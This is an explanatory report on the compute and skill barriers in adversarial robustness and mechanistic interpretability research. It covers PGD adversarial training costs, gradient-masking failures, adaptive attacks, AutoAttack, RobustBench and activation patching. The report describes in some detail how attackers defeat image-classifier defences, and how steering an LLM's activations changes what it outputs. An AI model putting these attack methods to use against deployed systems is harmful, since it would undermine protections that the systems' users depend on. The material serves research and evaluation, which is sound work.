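# Compute and skill barriers to entry in adversarial robustness and interpretability research

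## The two fields and what an experiment costs in each

Researchers in adversarial robustness try to make neural networks resist inputs that someone has altered to fool them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence, turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

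People concerned about the safety of AI had reasons to join either field. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presented altered inputs as a concrete safety problem that researchers could tackle in the short term. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning among its field's goals. But experiments in the two fields could require very different amounts of computing power. One team used 128 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic) to train a robust classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while much early work on the internals of language models ran in a free online notebook. This difference raises the questions of who could enter each field and how soon they had results, especially for newcomers, meaning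 people on a first research project in a field, whatever their earlier training.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the pixel values by about one unit on a scale of 0 to 255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

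Goodfellow and colleagues chose the nudges using the gradient of the training loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. For every pixel, the gradient shows whether a higher or a lower value would make the loss grow. They moved every pixel one small step in the direction that increased the loss, and named this the fast gradient sign method. In their explanation, the method is powerful because small changes add up. If a network sums *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and an attacker shifts each input by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so the sum can move a lot even when the change to each pixel is invisible.

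The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as an attack nested inside a training goal:

$$W(\theta,x,y)\;=\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to reach}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta,x,y)$$

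- θ stands for the network's parameters.
- *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, and 𝒟 the source of such pairs. The symbol 𝔼 takes the average over them.
- δ is the change that the attacker adds to *x*.
- 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most image work it holds every δ that alters no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget.
- *L* is the loss, and *W* is the worst loss the attacker can cause on one input.

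Researchers call the pair the min-max objective. The attack is the inner "max" problem of finding the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible, and training is the outer "min" problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss small even under that change. If the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, no permitted attack works. Researchers usually evaluate a finished model by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

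No known shortcut solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts somewhere within the budget, computes the gradient, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. It does this *K* times. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this search is good enough by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This made PGD a plausible stand-in for the worst attack that uses gradients, though they acknowledged that such attacks might miss rare, worse examples. They also found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones, so the attack's extra computation has to be run on a larger model.

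### Why the cost rises with the number of attack steps

A forward pass runs an input through the network to get an output. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse to get a gradient. An ordinary training step needs one of each. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that every step of PGD does too, because the attack must send the altered image through the whole network and back before it can alter the image again. With *K* attack steps and then the usual parameter update, adversarial training takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *SORA* (2026) likewise counts one forward and one backward pass per batch for ordinary training and eleven of each for training with ten-step PGD.

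Measured compute tends to be somewhat lower. A full backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and works out how to change each parameter. An attack needs only the first of these, because it changes the image, not the parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts an attack step as about two forward passes of compute and a full training step as about three. With those figures, the multiplier is 1 + 2*K*/3.

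Training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, as reported by Shafahi and colleagues. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports that one training pass through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 seconds for each attack step on a consumer graphics card.

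| Timing | Attack steps (*K*) | *K* + 1 | 1 + 2*K*/3 | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, Johnson and Rim | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, Johnson and Rim | 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

The MNIST multiples fall below even the lower estimate, probably because a network that small spends much of an ordinary training step on overheads that the attack does not repeat. *K* + 1 is best treated as a rule of thumb that tends to overestimate the multiple, but the finding that the multiple grows linearly with *K* is more reliable.

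More hardware helps only partly. A lab can split a batch of images across many GPUs, but it must run the attack steps in order because each starts from the altered image the last one produced. By the CIFAR-10 figures, a run that would have finished overnight on a single GPU takes nearly four days. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) argued that this delay slowed the whole field because researchers could not train models quickly enough to try out new ideas.

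The multiplier applies to training robust networks. Attacking a trained network takes far less compute, because the attacker computes gradients for a set of test images and never updates the parameters. A person with modest hardware could therefore break other people's defences long before they had enough compute to train a competitive robust network.

### What an interpretability experiment does

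In most mechanistic interpretability work, the researcher downloads a model that has already been trained and studies it. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual work as reverse engineering, in which the researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. Their practical standard for success is that someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, or to control or improve it.

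In practice, researchers interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation. At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text it is reading. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, observe that research on trained networks follows a common pattern in which the researcher inserts a little code between the model's steps to read or change the activations. In one example, they set three neurons to a fixed value in Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable language model with eight billion parameters. This makes the model complete the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

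Activation patching is a more controlled version of the same idea. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that takes three forward passes.

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer and one word the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower sentence.

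On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a patch at layer 20 changed the final prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when they translated the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the model's vocabulary, and "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Reading an activation this way shows only what information is present at that point, while overwriting the activation shows that the model's answer depends on it, at least for this pair of sentences. A proper study repeats the patch over many layers, words and sentence pairs.

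None of this changes the model's parameters, so the experiment requires no training. *RanAT4BIE* (2025) uses the usual estimate that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. The three-pass experiment therefore takes about as much compute as one training step on one sentence, and training a model takes an enormous number of such steps. Some interpretability methods do involve training. For instance, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and training it can take a lot of compute.

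### GPU-hours and FLOP

Researchers usually measure the compute an experiment uses in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for ten hours use 80. The unit is convenient but misleading for comparing experiments run on different generations of hardware. A FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is the same on any chip. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total as two FLOP. A forward pass through a language model uses each parameter about once for each piece of text, so it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per piece.

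NVIDIA's P100, V100 and H100 processors recur in the history of both fields. NVIDIA (2016) rated the P100 at 10 trillion FLOP per second in single precision, the standard number format. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) lists 15 trillion for the fastest V100, and NVIDIA rates the fastest H100 at 67 trillion. The fastest H100 can therefore do more than six times as much arithmetic in an hour as a P100.

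GPU-hours on different chips can't be converted at a fixed rate, because the chips' relative speed depends on the job. The V100 is 1.5 times as fast as the P100 in single precision. In the lower-precision formats that suit neural networks, the V100's special circuits reach 120 trillion FLOP per second against the P100's 21 trillion, which is nearly six times as fast. In NVIDIA's own test, a real training job took 18 hours on eight P100s (144 GPU-hours) and 7.4 hours on eight V100s (59 GPU-hours), a ratio of about 2.4. A total that adds P100, V100 and H100 hours together therefore has no clear meaning.

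FLOP can also measure the compute an interpretability experiment needs. Suppose a researcher patches every layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with twelve layers and about 124 million parameters, at each of ten word positions for 100 pairs of short sentences. That takes 12,000 forward passes and about 30 trillion FLOP, which a P100 would finish in three seconds at peak speed. Real programs reach only a fraction of the peak, so the job might take minutes, whereas the seven-step CIFAR-10 run took about 90 hours.

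### The compute barrier, the skill barrier and other obstacles

The compute barrier is the hardware a person needs to run an experiment that the field will take seriously. If the field expects results on ImageNet, the barrier is the hardware needed to run experiments on ImageNet. Johnson and Rim trained robust MNIST models on one consumer graphics card, but they decline to claim that their findings carry over to higher-resolution images.

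In mechanistic interpretability, the barrier to entry depends on the size of the model under study, mostly because larger models need more memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of GPU memory before any experiment begins. They also examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied small models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much stronger models were free to download. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure held researchers back. Some researchers may also have chosen small models because they are easier to study closely.

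The skill barrier is the knowledge and judgement a person needs before their results are likely to be correct and useful. It can remain when the compute barrier is gone. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked on Llama-3.1-8B through a shared remote server, so they didn't need their own GPUs. Of the ten who finished the tutorial, nine found signs of something interesting in prompts they had written themselves. They could pose a question and write a single prompt, but they struggled to design an experiment that would support a general conclusion, and one student produced more graphs than there was time to look at.

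More hardware doesn't prevent researchers from misreading patching results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that responds only when two earlier components, A and B, are both working. If a researcher copies A's activations from a prompt that works into one that does not, nothing changes because B is still broken, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. Copying in the other direction, from the broken prompt into the working one, reveals that both matter, because breaking either one stops the response. If either A or B were enough by itself, the first direction would be the better choice. The two experiments take the same compute, and choosing between them requires judgement.

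Robustness research has a skill barrier too. A defence can seem to work because it hides the gradient from the attacker, even though the network still makes the same mistakes. OpenAI's example is a classifier that reports only its top label rather than probabilities. Small changes to the image then produce no visible change in the output, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow. But an attacker can train a substitute model, find images that fool it, and very often fool the original with the same images. A newcomer who does not know to try this will wrongly report that the defence works.

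Mentors, salaries and software also matter, separately from compute and skill. Several of the philosophy students said they trusted the method because they had talked to the workshop's facilitators, a form of help that neither a GPU nor a textbook provides. A salary or grant pays for the months that a first project takes. Software determines how much engineering a researcher must do to test an idea. Dumas (2025) built *nnterp*, a single interface for more than 50 model variants, because an established library needed a hand-written adaptation for each new model design. A well-funded lab tends to provide a cluster, a supervisor, a salary and working code together, so a long list of robustness papers from such labs does not by itself prove that a lack of GPUs held everyone else back.

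## Robustness research on small images, 2013 to 2020

Robustness research was cheap to enter at first. Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described adversarial examples in 2013, and much of the work that followed used MNIST digits, which are 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square. One GPU could handle either dataset. It was much harder to tell whether a new defence worked, and many researchers with enough hardware got this wrong.

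### What an experiment cost

Attacking a trained network could take very little compute, since the fast gradient sign method computes only one gradient per image. Careful attacks took more compute. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge. They attacked the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 images from ImageNet. A researcher without a cluster could therefore study ImageNet classifiers, as long as somebody else had trained them.

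Training a robust network took longer than ordinary training, but on small images it could still be done on one processor. Forty-step adversarial training on MNIST takes under two minutes per pass through the data on the modern consumer card that Johnson and Rim used. Shafahi and colleagues put Mądry and colleagues' seven-step CIFAR-10 training at about four days on a Titan X, a high-end graphics card of the time, which agrees with their own timing of 5,418 minutes. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, timed ten-step training on two V100s. WideResNet-28x10, a common image classifier, took 14.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for ordinary training, and ResNet-50 took 6.8 hours, compared with 1.1. Robust training therefore used about 29 and 14 GPU-hours respectively, six to seven times as much as ordinary training.

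A person with one card could do a run like this, but research takes many runs. Comparing ten settings of the seven-step method would have taken about 38 days.

Researchers soon found ways to reduce the computation. Standard adversarial training uses separate backward passes to improve the attack and to update the network. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training used one backward pass for both. They repeated each batch of images several times in a row, so that the attack could build up over several steps, and made proportionally fewer passes through the data to keep the total number of training steps the same. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, almost exactly as long as ordinary training, so ten runs would take less than six days. The network classified 46.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step method.

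Gupta and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples from early in training have little effect on the finished network, because the attack computed them for parameters that were still far from their final values. They trained on ordinary images first and switched to adversarial ones later, which cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5.

### How a defence can look robust when it is not

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient that PGD follows without fixing the network's mistakes. One example is thermometer encoding, a defence published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

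1. The defence converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a brightness of 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 1 becomes six ones followed by four zeros.
2. A very slight change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Where a digit flips, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist.
3. PGD has no direction to follow, so it does not find an image that the network gets wrong.
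4. The researcher counts each failed attack as a success for the defence and reports a high robust accuracy.

PGD could not be run directly on thermometer encoding, so its designers wrote their own attack on the digits and trained the network against it. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced it on the backward pass with a smooth ramp of similar shape, which, unlike the encoding, has a slope. The network had been trained against a weaker attack, and its accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 50% at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network weaker.

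The original results already suggested that the direct attack was failing. When the designers tested their network on adversarial examples made for a different one, accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 80% under direct attack. An attacker who can see the whole network should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute.

Randomness can also make an attack's gradients unreliable. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Its designers considered an attack that covered many more draws, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws at each step, a technique that didn't need the amount of compute the designers had thought necessary.

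PixelDefend uses a second network to clean up an image before it reaches the classifier. The clean-up takes so many steps that the gradient vanishes on its way back through them, and the designers thought attacking the whole system would be too difficult and require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues skipped the clean-up on the backward pass, treating it as if it had left the image unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

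### How many defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness, without a mathematical guarantee, against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it, held up. Because the study covered every paper of this type at the conference, it is good evidence of what expert reviewers were accepting that year. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper, still describes adversarial training as robust in tests, though it scales poorly to large models.

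The usual remedy was to ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that almost no designers had tried one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they tested from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They had chosen the papers to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a designer could follow the recommended procedure and still be badly wrong about a defence's robustness.

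One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the loss jumps between many small regions and the gradient describes only the region the image is in. The designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps and gives the overall slope. After 100 attack steps using the averaged gradient, accuracy was 0.16%.

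That attack took a lot of computation, since 100 steps with 20,000 points each require two million gradients for a single image. But a computer can process the points in batches of any size, so the attack needs a long running time more than a large machine.

In another case, the designers had run PGD with two different loss functions, and at one setting the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the first and over 32% with the second. A newcomer could have overlooked the gap, but Tramèr and colleagues knew that the two success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points, so they read the code. The designers' version of PGD left out the step that keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and without it the attack barely changes the image when the network is confident.

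Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed in the literature but the designers had not used them well. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that he and his three co-authors spent two months on the thirteen defences. He blames part of the problem on training, because people from machine learning find it hard to think like attackers. He also points to a shortage of qualified reviewers, with 50 to 100 defences submitted to each of the three conferences. Incentives are weak too, he adds, because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

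Written guidance was of limited help. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack or a larger budget not helping the attacker, but cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass this test and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

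### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many robustness evaluations failed in familiar ways, so software could catch some of the failures. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another with no settings for the user to choose.

Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can ruin the attack. The improved versions start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and restart from the best image so far.

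The usual loss function causes trouble as well. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to produce this effect, although it changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss in which any such constant cancels out:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{r-c}{s_1-s_3}$$

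Here *c* is the network's score for the correct label and *r* is the highest score among the wrong labels, so the numerator is how far the best wrong label leads the correct one. The denominator is the gap between the highest score overall, *s*₁, and the third highest, *s*₃. The attack succeeds when the value is positive. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the new version of PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the usual loss, while a version with this kind of loss reduced it to zero.

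Of the other two attacks, one looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The other, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower accuracy under attack than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack can take up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random trials per image, but Croce and Hein estimated that it used about as much compute as the original evaluations had on average. The improvement therefore came mostly from the expertise they had built into the software rather than from extra compute.

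Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method saved most of the training time of standard adversarial training and had seemed to match its results. Under AutoAttack, however, the method's robust accuracy was 41.5%, against 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model, a gap that earlier attacks had not revealed.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. A user can test a model with two lines of code and download any of more than 80 robust models with two more. The downloads let people with little hardware study robust networks without training any. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

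RobustBench gets reliable scores partly by excluding networks that are hard to evaluate, namely those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. It also raises a warning when Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. One version of k-Winners-Take-All triggered this warning. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack cut that to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues cut it to 7.4% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

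Researchers still had to decide what to do after such a warning. Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack's results with their own on four defences and found that it only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. It also could not be applied directly to defences that try to detect and reject adversarial examples. They argued that any fixed attack will have such failures, because somebody can always build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Croce and Hein themselves presented AutoAttack only as the minimum test that any new defence should face.

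The software therefore helped some newcomers more than others. Someone who trained an ordinary classifier in a new way could get a credible score without expertise in attacks, but someone with an unusual design, such as a random or self-correcting network, still had to invent an attack on it. The best RobustBench entries were all variants of PGD adversarial training, so the software lowered the skill barrier most for the type of defence that took the most compute to train. Newcomers could get some help learning to attack unusual designs from a self-study course by Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, which Google published in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* describes the course's 24 practice defences as real ones, rewritten to be as simple as possible.

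### Who entered, and why they worked on CIFAR-10

Many people entered the field, judging by the number of papers. Carlini (2018) wrote a reading list because strangers kept emailing him to ask how to get started, and by November 2019 his separate list of all papers on adversarial examples had passed 1,000 papers. Croce and colleagues put the number above 3,000 in 2021. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that Carlini's list contained 13,697 papers when it stopped updating in September 2025, and the university's continuation of the list had added 2,806 by September 2026. Only a minority of these papers propose defences. *AutoAdvExBench* automatically filtered ten years of papers and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might concern defences.

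These totals count papers, so they can't show how many authors were newcomers or how many worked at universities. NeurIPS also hosted public competitions in 2017 and 2018, which gave people outside the established groups another way to take part, but a competition captures only the best defences at its deadline. The affiliations on the main evaluation papers suggest that researchers did not need to work at a large company to set the field's standards of evidence. Athalye was at MIT and his two co-authors were at Berkeley. Croce and Hein were at Tübingen, and RobustBench came from Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL in Switzerland. Tramèr and colleagues included one author from Google and three from universities. However, a handful of prominent papers is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

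Most researchers did not train robust ImageNet models. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only labs with hundreds of GPUs had been able to do so. The models that researchers collected for evaluation show how much the field concentrated on smaller images.

| Models evaluated | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
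| Main AutoAttack results, Croce and Hein | 9 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| RobustBench in 2021, per-pixel budget, Croce and colleagues | not covered | 63 | 14 | 6 |

CIFAR-100 uses images the same size as CIFAR-10's but has 100 labels instead of ten. Both ImageNet models in the AutoAttack results came from the same source.

Robustness research grew quickly, and most of its defences were for CIFAR-10. This fits the view that the cost of ImageNet training mainly led researchers to use smaller images rather than keeping them out of the field. Cost was probably not the only reason they used smaller images. Mądry and colleagues had released MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that became standard targets for new attacks, and a shared dataset made results easy to compare. The cost of ImageNet training may still have led some people to choose another field, and the counts do not include them.

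Methods that work on CIFAR-10's small images may also fail on larger ones. Researchers who wanted an ImageNet result without a cluster could try a defence that needed no adversarial training. Both ImageNet defences at ICLR 2018 took this approach, altering the image before passing it to a classifier, which could be an ordinary one. Attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

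## Adversarial training on ImageNet, 2016 to 2023

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. That is about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 has, and at the usual size of 224 pixels square, each has 49 times as many pixels. Even an ordinary epoch, or full pass through the training images, takes a lot of computation, and adversarial training multiplies that by roughly the number of attack steps plus one. From 2016 to 2019, researchers at Google and Facebook trained robust ImageNet classifiers on large clusters. By January 2020, university researchers were doing this with one to four graphics cards, although their networks only had to withstand much smaller changes to the image.

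### Training on clusters

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the first attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used 50 machines to train an Inception v3 classifier for about 150,000 updates. Half the images in every batch were adversarial examples, each made with a single gradient step.

Against attacks of the same kind with a budget of 16, the network classified 73.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. But when the attacker took many small steps instead of one, its accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that such a defence might need a much larger network.

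Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had partial success with multi-step training. They used 53 workers with one P100 each, including three spares, and training took about six days. When workers sent in updates as soon as they were ready, some updates were already out of date and training went badly, so the team synchronised the workers. Plain adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of only 3.9%. Adding logit pairing, which penalises the network when its scores for an image differ from its scores for the attacked version, raised this to 27.9%. Wong and colleagues list logit pairing among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

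Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, got far more out of plain adversarial training. They took 30 attack steps before every update, trained for 110 epochs, and split each batch of 4,096 images across 128 V100s. ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, trained in 38 hours and kept 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of 16. The 152-layer version took 52 hours and kept 52.5%. The paper's main new idea was to add blocks that smooth out the noise an attack causes in the network's activations. These raised the larger network's accuracy by another 3.2 percentage points, a small gain compared with that from plain training.

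Extra compute probably doesn't explain most of the jump from 3.9% to 49.7%. In NVIDIA's own training test, a V100 was about 2.4 times as fast as a P100. At that ratio, Kannan and colleagues used about two thirds as much compute as Xie and colleagues used for ResNet-101. The teams also used different networks and numbers of attack steps, and Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images, while Kannan and colleagues mixed in ordinary ones. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered most.

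The most compute-intensive runs came a year later. Robust networks usually lose accuracy on ordinary images, and Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, tried to reduce this drop by giving each training image its own perturbation budget. In each epoch, their program attacked each image with a slightly larger budget than last time. If the attack succeeded, the program tried the old budget, and if that succeeded too, it used a slightly smaller one. ResNet-152 then classified 67.4% of ordinary images correctly, up from 57.3% with standard adversarial training, but its robust accuracy at a budget of 16 fell from 40.4% to 27.9%. These runs took about twice as many GPU-hours as Xie and colleagues' runs on the same networks, probably in large part because the search for budgets added one or two ten-step attacks per image to the usual 30 steps.

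| Training run | Network | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | 53 P100s | about 144 | about 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100s | 38 | 4,864 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100s | 52 | 6,656 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 64 V100s | 92 | 5,888 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100s | 78 | 9,984 |
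| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100s | 94 | 12,032 |

Xie and colleagues timed their networks without the smoothing blocks, so their best model may have taken somewhat longer to train. Kurakin and colleagues did not report a training time. A person with a single V100 would have needed nearly seven months for the smallest run in the table, and a research project takes more than one run.

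Some people from outside the companies got to use these clusters. Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University and Yogesh Balaji of the University of Maryland did their work as interns at Facebook, and Harini Kannan was a member of Google Brain's residency programme. Each was the first author of their paper. They got past the compute barrier by winning a temporary place at a company that owned a cluster. Three papers can't show how many other people wanted such a place and failed to get one.

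### Researchers without a cluster

*Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), by Zheng, Chen and Ren of the State University of New York at Buffalo, proposed a defence that needed less compute than adversarial training. Zheng, Chen and Ren wanted to compare the two on ImageNet, so they estimated how long adversarial training would take. A ten-step attack on ImageNet's 50,000 test images took about two hours on one TITAN graphics card. They assumed that training would need at least 100 times as many adversarial examples as Mądry and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10, or about 900 million. At that rate, generating the examples would take over 1,500 days. They reported that they "were not able to run" the comparison and left it out.

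The estimate of 900 million examples was too high. That is about 700 epochs of ImageNet, and Xie and colleagues used 110. But even 110 epochs would take about 235 days on one card, so a more accurate estimate would not have changed the decision.

Their own defence took less than two days to train on one card. It pushes each pixel value towards one of a few fixed levels before the classifier sees it, and the classifier trains on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples. Zheng, Chen and Ren acknowledged that this seemed to mask gradients, as many broken defences had done. With a perturbation budget of 4, robust accuracy was 32.6% under ordinary PGD and 22.6% when the attack bypassed the new layer. In 2018 nobody knew whether adversarial training would have done better at that budget. In 2019, "free" adversarial training reached 31.8% at the same budget, although on a different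 network. Because the Buffalo team lacked hardware, it chose a type of defence that takes more skill to evaluate and had no adversarially trained baseline to help readers judge the result.

### Three cheaper ways to train

Shafahi and colleagues brought the cost down to a single workstation with the "free" method that they had also used on CIFAR-10. The program works through each batch of images like this:

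1. It adds the current change, δ, to the images and runs them through the network.
2. One backward pass gives two gradients, one for the network's parameters and one for the pixels.
3. The program uses the first gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.
4. It uses the second to move δ by a full step of size ε so that the loss rises, then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget.
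5. It repeats these steps *m* times on the same batch, and starts the next batch with the δ left over from this one.

In symbols, with τ for the size of the parameter update:

$$g_\theta=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad g_x=\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,g_\theta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_x),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

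An ordinary attack keeps the network's weights fixed while it searches for the worst change to the image. Here training updates the weights after every attack step, so each step uses a slightly outdated gradient, but the attack needs no backward passes beyond those training already runs.

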